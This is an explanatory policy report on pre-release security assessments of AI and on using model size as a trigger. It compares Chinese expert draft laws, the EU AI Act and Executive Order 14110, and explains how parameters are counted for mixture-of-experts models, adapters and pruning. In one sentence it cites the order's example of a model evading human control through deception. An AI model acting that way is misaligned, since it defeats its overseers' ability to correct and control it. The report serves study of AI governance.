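# Security assessment of high-risk AI before deployment, and the use of model size to trigger it

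## What is assessed before deployment, and what sets off an assessment

A pre-deployment security assessment examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system's risks and safeguards and is completed before users get access. The developer, an outside firm, or a public authority can carry it out. Some laws and draft laws require such an assessment for certain systems, and some use the size of the underlying model, counted in parameters, to help decide which systems need closer examination.

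Any scheme of this kind must specify which systems need assessment and what the assessor examines. A trigger is a fact that makes an assessment compulsory or stricter. It may concern the model, its use or the company behind it. A trigger needs to be easy to check because someone has to check every system, including the many that turn out to be harmless. The assessment itself can be slow and expensive. A number can therefore work well as a trigger even if it is almost no help in judging whether a system is safe. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold for computing power as a filter that sets off further scrutiny, "rather than an end in and of itself".

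AI systems built on small and large models could both do serious harm, in very different ways. For example, a hospital might use a small model to rank emergency patients so that staff treat the most urgent first. A technology company might offer a general chatbot, built on one of the largest models, that millions of people ask about everything from homework to chest pain.

### Models, systems and size

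A model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content. Its parameters, often called "weights", are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what output a given input produces. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, defines "model" and "parameters" this way. The hospital's model could be very simple: it could take forty facts about a patient (age, pulse, hours waited and so on), multiply each by its own number, and add the results and one constant. That model would have 41 parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion.

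A second common measure of size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. The article puts the largest models of its time, including Llama 3.1 405B, at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a one followed by 25 zeros. Models with more parameters usually take more compute to train, but a model with fewer parameters can take more than a larger one.

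Models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks are called foundation models, or "general-purpose AI models" in EU law.

People use an AI model only as part of a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture (the layout of the network), and a system as a model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, makes much the same distinction. In its recitals, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves.

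A parameter count describes only the model, but harm may come from other parts of an application. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added elicited the material. An assessor who looked only at the model might well have passed it. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users, but the data may already have influenced the model in ways that changes to the service could not undo.

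The same model, with no change to its parameters, can also be used in products that need quite different scrutiny. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples for the AI Act, describes two chatbots for officials who decide on applications for care or healthcare benefits. One answers legal questions about the applicant's case and counts as high-risk, the Act's category for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights and therefore carry extra duties. The other only looks up facts such as the applicant's age, and is exempt from those duties as long as the official reviews what it supplies.

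### What "security" covers

Much of the discussion of "security assessment" comes from China, where the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and a secure system as one that withstands technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of its code. If a hospital uses a model to order its patient list, it is a security failure if a hacker can reorder the list, and a safety failure if the model puts heart attacks at the bottom without any interference. An *anquan* assessment should catch both.

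*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft that Chinese legal scholars put forward for discussion, calls in its English version for a "security risk assessment" before release. The list of what the assessment must cover begins with bias and discrimination and goes on to the public interest and the rights of individuals. Translators have to pick one English word each time, and "security" could mislead readers here into expecting a test of firewalls.

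### Why act before release

Most products reach the market without any official's permission. If a product hurts someone, the victim can sue or a regulator can fine the maker, which gives the maker a reason to be careful. The economic case for also regulating safety in advance predates modern AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each approach costs to run.

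Ability to pay matters most for the chatbot. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies parties whose assets fall short of the harm they may cause. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion releases a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. In general, with probability *p*, harm *H* and assets *A*, society's expected loss is *p* × *H* and the company's is *p* × the smaller of *A* and *H*. Spending $10 million to remove the risk would therefore benefit society but cost the company more than it could expect to save. Liability insurance narrows the gap if the cover is large enough. The hospital is less likely to have this problem because it can usually compensate the family of one patient.

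The chance that nobody sues weakens liability in the hospital's case. A patient whom the model ranks too low may die in the waiting room, and the family may never learn that a model was used to rank patients. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), a legal paper, compares AI harms to privacy and public health harms, which can remain latent for a long time. It also reports an argument by the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski that rules that apply in advance can prevent harm by shaping how developers design a system, whereas a court can often only award compensation afterwards.

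Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and they cannot undo the release of these open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take down such a model, which deters casual misuse, but that copies survive on other sites and private machines. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once. The argument from irreversibility is therefore much stronger for open-weight releases than for hosted ones. Theft of a hosted model's weights could remove this difference, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

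### What acting early costs

Shavell's two other considerations favour waiting until harm occurs. First, the developer normally knows its own model better than an official does, which is a reason to let it choose its precautions and make it pay when they fail. Second, a lawsuit costs money only when something has gone wrong, whereas assessments cost money for every system assessed, most of which would have harmed no one.

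*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the objection in terms of current AI policy, arguing that enforcement after the fact should remain the main way to police illegal conduct that AI makes possible, and that existing liability already gives firms a reason to take care before they deploy. It argues that more paperwork would add to a large compliance burden without settling what responsible deployment looks like in a given setting. However, the paper rejects tort liability (the ordinary law of civil wrongs) as the way to make developers of the most advanced models bear the costs they impose on others, though it insists that they must bear those costs to some meaningful extent.

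Delaying deployment can also harm people. If the hospital's new model ranks patients better than tired staff do, each month of assessment is a month of worse rankings. A trigger set too low also catches many harmless systems, which burdens both regulators and developers. In 2017 only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute, but by the time of *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* more than 200 had. A regulator that had set its threshold at that level in 2017 would have ended up with about a hundred times as many models to assess.

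Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The EU responded by varying the burden. Its AI Act bans a few uses, regulates high-risk ones tightly, requires openness with users in some others, and places no new duties on the vast majority of systems, such as spam filters and video games. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, traces the Act to two principles: precaution, which justifies acting on serious threats before the science is certain, and proportionality, which forbids burdens greater than the aim requires. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, not to zero, and Teichmann notes that for harms such as bias the Act gives no number for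 what is acceptable.

Control before release is easiest to justify when the developer could not pay for the possible harm, when victims would struggle to trace it to its source, or when nobody could reverse it. None of these conditions holds for a music recommender, so ordinary liability is enough.

### From a file in a drawer to a licence

Governments can attach very different amounts of control to the same assessment.

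The lightest form is self-assessment, in which the developer examines its own system and keeps a written report in case an authority asks for it. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers keep the report for at least three years and be allowed to hire an outside organisation to do the assessment. Self-assessment is cheap and quick, but it leaves the judgement to the developer, who has the most to gain from a favourable result.

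Filing means sending the documents to an authority, which records them and may ask for more. Officials at least learn that the system exists. Filing is not the same as getting permission, but if the developer has to wait for the filing to be recorded before releasing the system, an authority that keeps asking for more documents can hold up the release about as effectively as one that refuses it.

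In a third-party audit, someone independent of the developer checks the system or the organisation against a set of standards. An audit can only be as good as those standards and the access the auditor gets. Audits have quickly become a higher priority in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

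The strictest form is a licence, without which release is unlawful. The MONITOR Act, a bill from the US senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They find that the bill and two other proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would all let the government block dangerous models. If officials do nothing, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, while one they only have the power to block can be released.

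A government can also require permission before a model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing oversight of very large training runs in stages. Developers would first notify the government of these runs. Later, they would submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. In time, they might also have to wait for approval, as with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

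### Which of the two systems a size trigger would catch

If a law required an assessment of every model with more than ten billion parameters, it would cover a chatbot the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has about forty times that many. It would exempt the hospital's model, which has only 41 parameters, even though that model helps decide who sees a doctor first. A limit low enough to include the hospital's model would also include sales forecasts, spam filters and a large share of the statistics that ordinary offices produce.

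Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses without reference to model size, and the list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission confirms in its examples that a system for prioritising patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no diagnosis. According to Validaitor, a compliance firm, the duties for high-risk systems apply to emergency triage from 2 December 2027.

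Annex III lists uses, so it covers a general chatbot only when someone puts the chatbot to a listed use. Much of the worry about very large models, however, concerns abilities that nobody planned or noticed before release. Model size is easy to measure and serves as a proxy for capability, which is hard to measure. Larger models tend to be more capable, with occasional unexpected jumps, so a large parameter count is a reason to look more closely even when nobody can yet name a specific danger.

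Some systems meet neither kind of trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, a specialised drug-design model, as evidence that not all risks come from large models. When researchers set it to seek the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. A size threshold meant for chatbots would miss such a model, and Annex III has no entry for drug design.

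## Where laws and draft laws use parameter counts

Legal texts that mention parameter counts mostly use them to describe a kind of model, and less often to assign duties. The EU's AI Act and a revoked US order both give a number only to help define a class of models. A draft law by Chinese scholars attaches extra duties to model size but leaves the number blank. None of these texts requires a developer to assess a model before release solely because it has many parameters.

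### The Chinese scholars' draft of March 2024

The draft by Zhang and colleagues has no legal force, and its last article leaves the effective date blank. Its seven authors came from six universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

Under Article 42, everyone who develops or provides an AI product or service has to carry out a security risk assessment before offering it. The assessment has to cover four matters:

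- whether the system may be biased or discriminate;
- its effect on the public interest and on individuals' rights, and its security risks;
- whether an ethics review has taken place as the law requires;
- whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and suited to the level of risk.

If the product later changes significantly, the developer has to do the assessment again.

This duty applies regardless of model size. A hospital that builds a 41-parameter model to rank emergency patients must answer the same four questions as the company behind a chatbot with 405 billion parameters. Article 42 prescribes no tests and sets no pass mark, and ordinary developers keep the report in their own files. A developer who took the words "security risks" seriously would have to find out what the model can do, but a careless one could complete the assessment without testing the model.

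Article 50 defines "critical AI" partly by size. The category covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models whose "compute, parameters, and scale of use" reach a level that the draft does not specify. Other laws and regulations can add to it. The hospital's model would be critical at any size because patients' lives depend on it. The chatbot would qualify because of its scale if the level is set near the size of today's large models.

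Critical AI carries a good deal of extra work:

- Developers and providers must set up a security management body and name a person responsible for protection (Article 52).
- Providers must register on a national platform (Article 53).
- At least once a year, developers and providers must assess the system or hire someone to do so, fix what they find and report to the authority (Article 54).
- Officials carry out regular assessments of their own, inspect and test at random, and commission outside audits when necessary (Article 62).

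Liability for injuries also differs. The provider of an ordinary AI product is liable if it has failed in its duties under the law, while the provider of critical AI is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 85). Having to prove this could matter more than the paperwork to a company deciding how large a model to build.

Every provider must do the first assessment, so model size triggers only the extra duties. The order of events confirms this. Officials decide which systems are critical and notify the provider, who then has seven working days to register. The authority has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material. These articles do not require the provider to keep the product off the market in the meantime.

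The size clause is also awkward to apply before release. Compute and parameters are fixed once training ends, but a model that nobody has used yet has no "scale of use". The draft does not settle whether a foundation model must reach the level on all three measures or on any one of them. The English "and" suggests all three, in which case even an enormous model could not qualify before launch unless officials counted expected users. If one measure is enough, a parameter count alone could make a model critical.

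Two months later 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"), published essays by people who had worked on this draft and a rival one. Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting group, describes the foundation models in question as those that reach a certain level of capability, and mentions neither parameters nor compute. Cheng Ying, another of the drafters, wants the law's scope to depend on where people use a system, what it can do and how many users it has. Both descriptions suggest that the drafters cared about capability and reach, and included parameters because officials could count them.

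Leaving out a number was deliberate, or at least consistent with the rest of the design. Article 61 leaves the grading standards to the supervising departments, which are to adjust them as technology and uses change. Zhang Linghan defends this as a way to keep up with the technology and avoid treating all AI alike. It would also spare the legislature from amending the statute every time models grew. But a company planning its next model could not learn from the law whether the model would be critical, and would have to wait for the departments' standards and then for the notice.

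#### Large models outside the clause, and small ones that may owe similar duties

Article 95 exempts free and open-source AI from the entire law. A developer that released the country's largest model as free and open-source would need no yearly report and not even the basic assessment under Article 42. Han Xuzhi, who also worked on the draft, argues in the essays by 杨 and colleagues that open-source providers cannot effectively control what others do with their models, and that extra duties would damage an ecosystem the industry relies on. But lack of control after release is also the best reason to assess a model beforehand, so the exemption serves industrial policy better than security.

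Scientific research is also exempt. Han argues that university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality rules for work that never becomes a product. If a developer intends to turn the work into a product for others, Han would apply the law from the development stage.

Some models too small to reach any size threshold may still face duties similar to those for critical AI. Article 77 requires developers of general AI to assess its safety regularly, taking account of its risks and capabilities, and to report the results to the authorities. The draft defines general AI as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. A small chatbot that drafts letters and explains tax forms arguably fits this definition. If it does, Article 77 would cover much of what Article 50 covers, but without a size threshold, and the drafters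 would need to explain why they want both.

### The Model AI Law: a list and permits

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, drafted a model AI law whose first version does not mention a parameter count in any article. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, offers an English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The model law is also a proposal without legal force.

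Its main instrument is a "negative list" of AI products and services that require a permit before anyone can research, develop or provide them. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China, and the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. The application must include a security assessment report. The authority has ten working days for a preliminary review and 45 days from acceptance to decide, with a possible extension of ten days. Working without a permit can cost up to 4 percent of the previous year's revenue.

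This control is much stricter than anything model size triggers in the scholars' draft, and it starts earlier. A company needs permission before it begins research on a listed product, so its first security assessment report can cover plans, staff and safeguards but cannot include test results for the finished model.

Providers of AI that is not on the list must file documents, including a self-assessment, within ten working days of offering the service. Article 33 of the Model Law requires security testing before any AI goes on the market, listed or not, which matches the scholars' idea of a basic check for everyone. Under Article 43, developers of foundation models must also set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a social responsibility report every year. These duties do not depend on the model's size.

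*Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, describes the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft as flexible and tiered. Its description of the Model Law fits the permits well but the rest of the law less well, since most providers would only have to file, and only after their service was running.

#### What goes on the list

Version 1.0 gives the authority little guidance on what to put on the list. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Jason Zhou calls the draft "hazy" on which AI capabilities count as high-risk and notes that it does not define foundation models either. Zhou, who works at Concordia AI, the organisation that arranged the translation, otherwise finds the draft flexible and pragmatic. He thinks whether the law balances innovation and safety will depend on exactly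 what is on the list.

The criteria in Article 23 support his view. The authority is to consider how important the AI is to economic and social development, and how much harm could follow "if attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized". China's Data Security Law of 2021 grades data in very similar terms. The test makes sense for data, because the main danger is that the wrong person gets hold of it. It suits AI less well, since a triage model can rank patients badly without being hacked, and Article 23, read literally, does not cover that risk.

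Zhou Hui, the leader of the CASS team, came closest to replying in the 2024 essays by 杨 and colleagues, when the draft had reached version 2.0. Zhou writes that AI changes quickly and that the drafters wanted to avoid unclear risk grades, which would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. A published list would let a company look up whether it needs a permit. Version 1.0 already required the authority to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect.

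This answers part of the criticism, because companies would have fair warning if the entries were precise. But the legislature still would not know what it was voting for, because the statute would delegate the most important choice almost without conditions. A list also might not remove the problem of size. An official who had to write a usable entry for dangerous general-purpose models might well write "foundation models with more than so many parameters".

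Version 2.0 added a trigger based on the number of users, not parameters. As Zhou Hui outlines it, providers not on the list have to file only once their service reaches a certain number of users, and those who only do research do not have to file. He describes permits as supervision in advance and filing as supervision afterwards. A user count suits supervision afterwards because a provider learns how many users it has by running the service.

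*中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China"), an essay published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in June 2026, makes a more general objection to lists. It argues that a law built only around a list of risks may not reflect how AI capabilities develop, because it treats AI as uniform and overlooks differences in capability, stage of development and setting. This is a fair objection to negative lists, and it also applies to parameter counts, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do.

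### How far China's legislation has got

Neither draft has become law. China still had no single national AI law in early November 2026, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the business news site Caixin (财新网). Companies that offer generative AI to the public already face security assessment and filing under narrower rules from the internet regulator.

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans as an item to prepare for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. In its 2025 plan, it dropped the draft and promised instead to advance legislation for the "sound development" of AI. In a commentary that Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) translates at length, Zhang Linghan denied that AI legislation had become less important or urgent. She said the new wording was meant to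 coordinate a general AI law with laws on data, algorithms and particular uses, and noted that other laws had passed after being left out of annual plans. Her examples show that a bill can pass after leaving a plan, but not that this one was likely to.

Also in 2025, Quan Heng and other deputies to the National People's Congress kept pressing for an AI law. Their proposal would sort AI into prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks and low-risk systems, which are close to the EU's categories. Its published points include assessments of social impact but no measure of model size. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, a comprehensive framework like the EU's would be a real surprise in China, and the likely outcome is something between a full AI law and the present patchwork.

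The plans for 2026, published on 11 May, were more favourable to AI legislation. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee asked only that the bodies concerned research and draft legislation, with a review to follow as circumstances allowed. In *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview article in *Legal Daily* (法治日报), Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS says China's approach is to deal with separate problems first and write a unified law when the time is right. For the next three to five years, he recommends improving the rules on security assessment and algorithm filing, and eventually moving them from departmental rules into higher-ranking legislation. That could strengthen pre-deployment assessment in China even if neither of the scholars' drafts passes.

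In October 2026, institutes at Zhejiang University published version 1.0 of their own expert draft. Scholars interviewed for 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) say the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many advance procedures and heavy burdens on small firms. Both earlier drafts would extend the kind of control that these companies complain about.

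On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said that the government would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session at which, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The report lists no AI law among those adopted.

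Much of a draft law written by scholars may never be enacted. Graham Webster, introducing the DigiChina forum, recalls that a CASS team drafted a personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request. The project then stalled for years, and little of that draft appears in the law that took effect in 2021. A clause on parameter counts written in 2024 could become outdated even faster.

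### Executive Order 14110: one condition among several

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, in October 2023. The order included a parameter figure in its definition of potentially dangerous AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so the definition no longer has legal effect.

Under the order, a "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from the data without human labels. It had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control through deception. A model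 that met these conditions fell under the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users.

The definition therefore excluded huge models with no dangerous ability, as well as small models with a great deal of it. It would also have excluded MegaSyn, the drug-design model that produced candidate nerve agents, whatever its size, because MegaSyn did not meet the condition on breadth of use.

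"Tens of billions" is also hard to apply to borderline cases. Llama 3.1 405B clearly has that many parameters, and a model with eight billion clearly does not. A model with 14 billion is debatable, since "tens" most naturally means twenty or more but could include ten. The vagueness did little harm because the order's reporting requirement did not depend on the phrase. An interim threshold in training compute applied until the Commerce Department set technical conditions.

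Companies developing such models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They did not need the government's approval before release. Cheng Ying, writing in 杨 and colleagues, understood mandatory disclosure to apply only to models more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and thought the order treated models already on the market lightly. On that reading, the duty applied to far fewer models than the parameter figure might suggest.

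The order also required the Commerce Department to consult on dual-use foundation models whose weights are widely available, so the parameter figure in the definition helped set the consultation's scope. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, recommended monitoring the risks of open weights and did not call for immediate restrictions.

### The EU AI Act: a sign of generality and a factor to weigh

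The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The Act mentions the number of parameters in three places, each for a different purpose.

The only parameter figure in the EU AI Act is in recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. It suggests that models with "at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as showing significant generality, which is part of the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The recital uses size as evidence that a model can do many different things, not that it is dangerous, so the figure is low. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters.

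A recital helps courts and officials interpret the articles but does not bind anyone by itself. The provider of a model with 900 million parameters could not rely on the recital to avoid the rules if the model plainly met the definition. The European Commission has since adopted training compute as its main marker of generality, so the one-billion-parameter figure matters even less in practice.

A provider whose model counts as general-purpose must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Annex XI, the documentation must state the model's architecture and number of parameters. This rule only requires providers to disclose the count, which officials can use as a starting point when they compare models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless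 their models pose systemic risk.

The Act also uses parameter counts in identifying models with "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable or influential models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute passes a threshold, but the Commission can also designate models that fall below it. When it does so, it must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII. The first is the number of parameters, and the others are the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, reach in the EU market and the number of registered end-users.

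Annex XIII sets no parameter threshold and assigns no weight to any criterion. The Commission could designate a fairly small model with remarkable test results and many users, and could choose not to designate a very large one. This flexibility avoids the worst errors of a fixed cutoff, but a provider below the compute threshold cannot work out its legal position from the size of its model.

Under Article 55, the provider of a designated model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties come closer to a security assessment than anything a parameter count led to under the US order, but the provider does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

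### One billion in a US bill

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in the US House in December 2023, also used the figure of one billion parameters. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to set rules on what developers disclose about their training data and methods. The bill did not require a security assessment, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

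The bill's definition of a foundation model closely followed the one in Biden's order, including the condition about serious risks to security and public health. But the order, issued two months earlier, set the minimum size at tens of billions of parameters, while the bill covered models that "generally" have at least one billion, a threshold at least ten times smaller.

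## Counting parameters and choosing the number

A legislature could fill the blank in the Chinese scholars' draft by classifying every foundation model with more than 100 billion parameters as critical. This threshold is hypothetical, chosen to make counting rules easy to compare. Two engineers applying it to the same model could get parameter counts that differ by a factor of thirty. To make the rule usable, the legislature would have to specify which parameters count and whether the count covers a single model or everything behind a product. It would also need a reason for choosing 100 billion instead of 50 or 500 billion.

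Some counting choices matter only for models near the threshold. A language model contains a table, called the embedding, that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and usually another, called the unembedding, that turns its final result back into a token. Engineers sometimes leave these out of the count. *KITE* (2026), a paper on enlarging language models, lists one model at 46.7 billion parameters with these parts and 46.1 billion without. The effect can be larger in smaller models. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 1.16 billion are in the embedding and unembedding. A threshold of 20 billion would cover this model only if those parts were counted.

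### Total or active parameters

The widest disagreements come from mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open-weight models. An ordinary, or dense, model uses nearly all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of most layers with many parallel blocks, called experts. Each of these layers also has a small component called a router, which scores the layer's experts for each token and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer. The next token may go to quite different experts, so the developer has to keep all of them available.

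The total count includes every expert. The active count includes only the parameters that process any one token.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 shows how far apart the two can be. Its developers' report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives it 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones. Most of the gap follows from simple arithmetic:

- An expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters.
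- With 384 such experts in each of 60 layers, the model has 1.01 trillion parameters in these experts alone.
- A token goes through eight of the 384 in each layer, plus one shared expert that processes every token, so it uses about 24 billion expert parameters.
- The parts that every token passes through account for the other 9 billion or so.

Kimi K2's total parameter count is ten times a 100-billion-parameter threshold, but its active parameter count is less than a third of that threshold.

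Many other models fall into the same gap. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares five open-weight models that have between 375 and 975 billion parameters in total, and none has more than 55 billion active. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar model from a South Korean government project. The model card *Kimi K3* describes a much larger successor to Kimi K2, which exceeds 100 billion even by its active count. (A.X K2 and K2-Horizon come from other developers, despite their names.)

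| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Counts above 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5.1 | Total only |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 375 | 23 | Total only |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 | 405 | Both |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | Total only |
| A.X K2 | 688 | 33 | Total only |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | Total only |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | Both |

One model can be larger than another by total parameters but smaller by active parameters. Kimi K2, for example, has 54 percent more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but about an eighth fewer active ones.

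The experts that a token skips still add to what a model can do, and the active count leaves them out, though a drafter might prefer that count because it is closer to the work a model does on each token. In small-scale experiments for *Kimi K2*, models with the same number of active parameters predicted text better when they had more experts to choose from. A model with eight times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times as much training compute to reach a given accuracy as one with 48 times as many. A.X K2 has 256 experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, but both models have 33 billion active parameters, so a rule based on active parameters would treat them as the same size.

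Extra experts can help less when developers repeat training data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) studied models with 81.8 million active parameters and between 81.8 and 764.6 million total parameters. It found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more when data is repeated, which means they learn the training text too closely to do as well on new text.

Published counts of active parameters for the same model also vary by source. OpenAI gives 5.1 billion for gpt-oss-120b, while NVIDIA's catalogue page, *gpt oss 120b*, lists 5.7 billion. OpenAI leaves out the embedding, which has about 0.6 billion parameters, so NVIDIA probably included it.

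The total parameter count is a better basis for a trigger than the active count. An inspector can calculate it from the weights, and a developer cannot lower it by changing a setting. It also covers models that take little computing power to run, such as gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single 80 GB chip, but this is a small burden if the first review is short.

### Adapters, groups of models and smaller versions

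An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained to change how an existing model behaves without changing the original parameters. A common kind adds the product of two thin grids of parameters to one large grid in the model. A grid of 7,168 by 7,168 has 51.4 million parameters, while two thin grids of 7,168 by 16 have 229,376 in total, or 0.45 percent as many. A rule that counted only the new parameters would classify an adapted trillion-parameter model as tiny, so the rule should count an adapter together with the model it modifies.

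The developer can also permanently add the adapter's numbers to the numbers in the original grid, which returns the count to where it started even though the model's behaviour has changed. EU law measures modifications by training compute instead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. A parameter rule could use the combined count to decide whether a product is in scope, and a separate test like this one to decide whether its modifier must have it assessed again.

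Some products rely on several models. NVIDIA describes Kimi-K2.6 as a trillion-parameter model with a 400-million-parameter component for images, able to coordinate up to 300 sub-agents. The image component hardly affects the count. Counting every sub-agent separately would give 300 trillion parameters, which makes no sense if they all run on the same weights. It would be better to count each distinct set of weights once and add up all the sets the product uses to answer requests. The rule also needs a limit, such as counting only the models that the provider controls. Otherwise, the count for a chatbot that looks up the weather would have to include the forecasting service's model.

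A rule that refers only to "a model" may not cover groups of models that work together. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) count calls to other models as part of the system, and note that there is no agreed boundary between a model and a system.

Developers can also shrink a large model by pruning it, which removes parameters that contribute little to its output. Pruning a fifth of the parameters from a model with 110 billion leaves 88 billion. Heim and Koessler note that pruning does not necessarily reduce capability or risk. The rule could therefore use the highest count the model had at any stage of its development. Some pruning methods set parameters to zero but leave them in the file, and the simplest approach is to count them too. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, leaves the count unchanged.

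Distillation is harder to deal with. It trains a new, smaller model to imitate a larger one, so the small model's parameters were never part of the large model. If a rule assigned every distilled model the larger model's parameter count, a small model that explains tax forms might need a close review merely because its developer used a large model to write training examples.

A clause covering most of these cases might count "all distinct trained parameters in the models that the provider controls and the product uses, including embeddings, experts and adapters, at any precision, before pruning". Distillation would need a separate clause.

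### Checking the count from the weights

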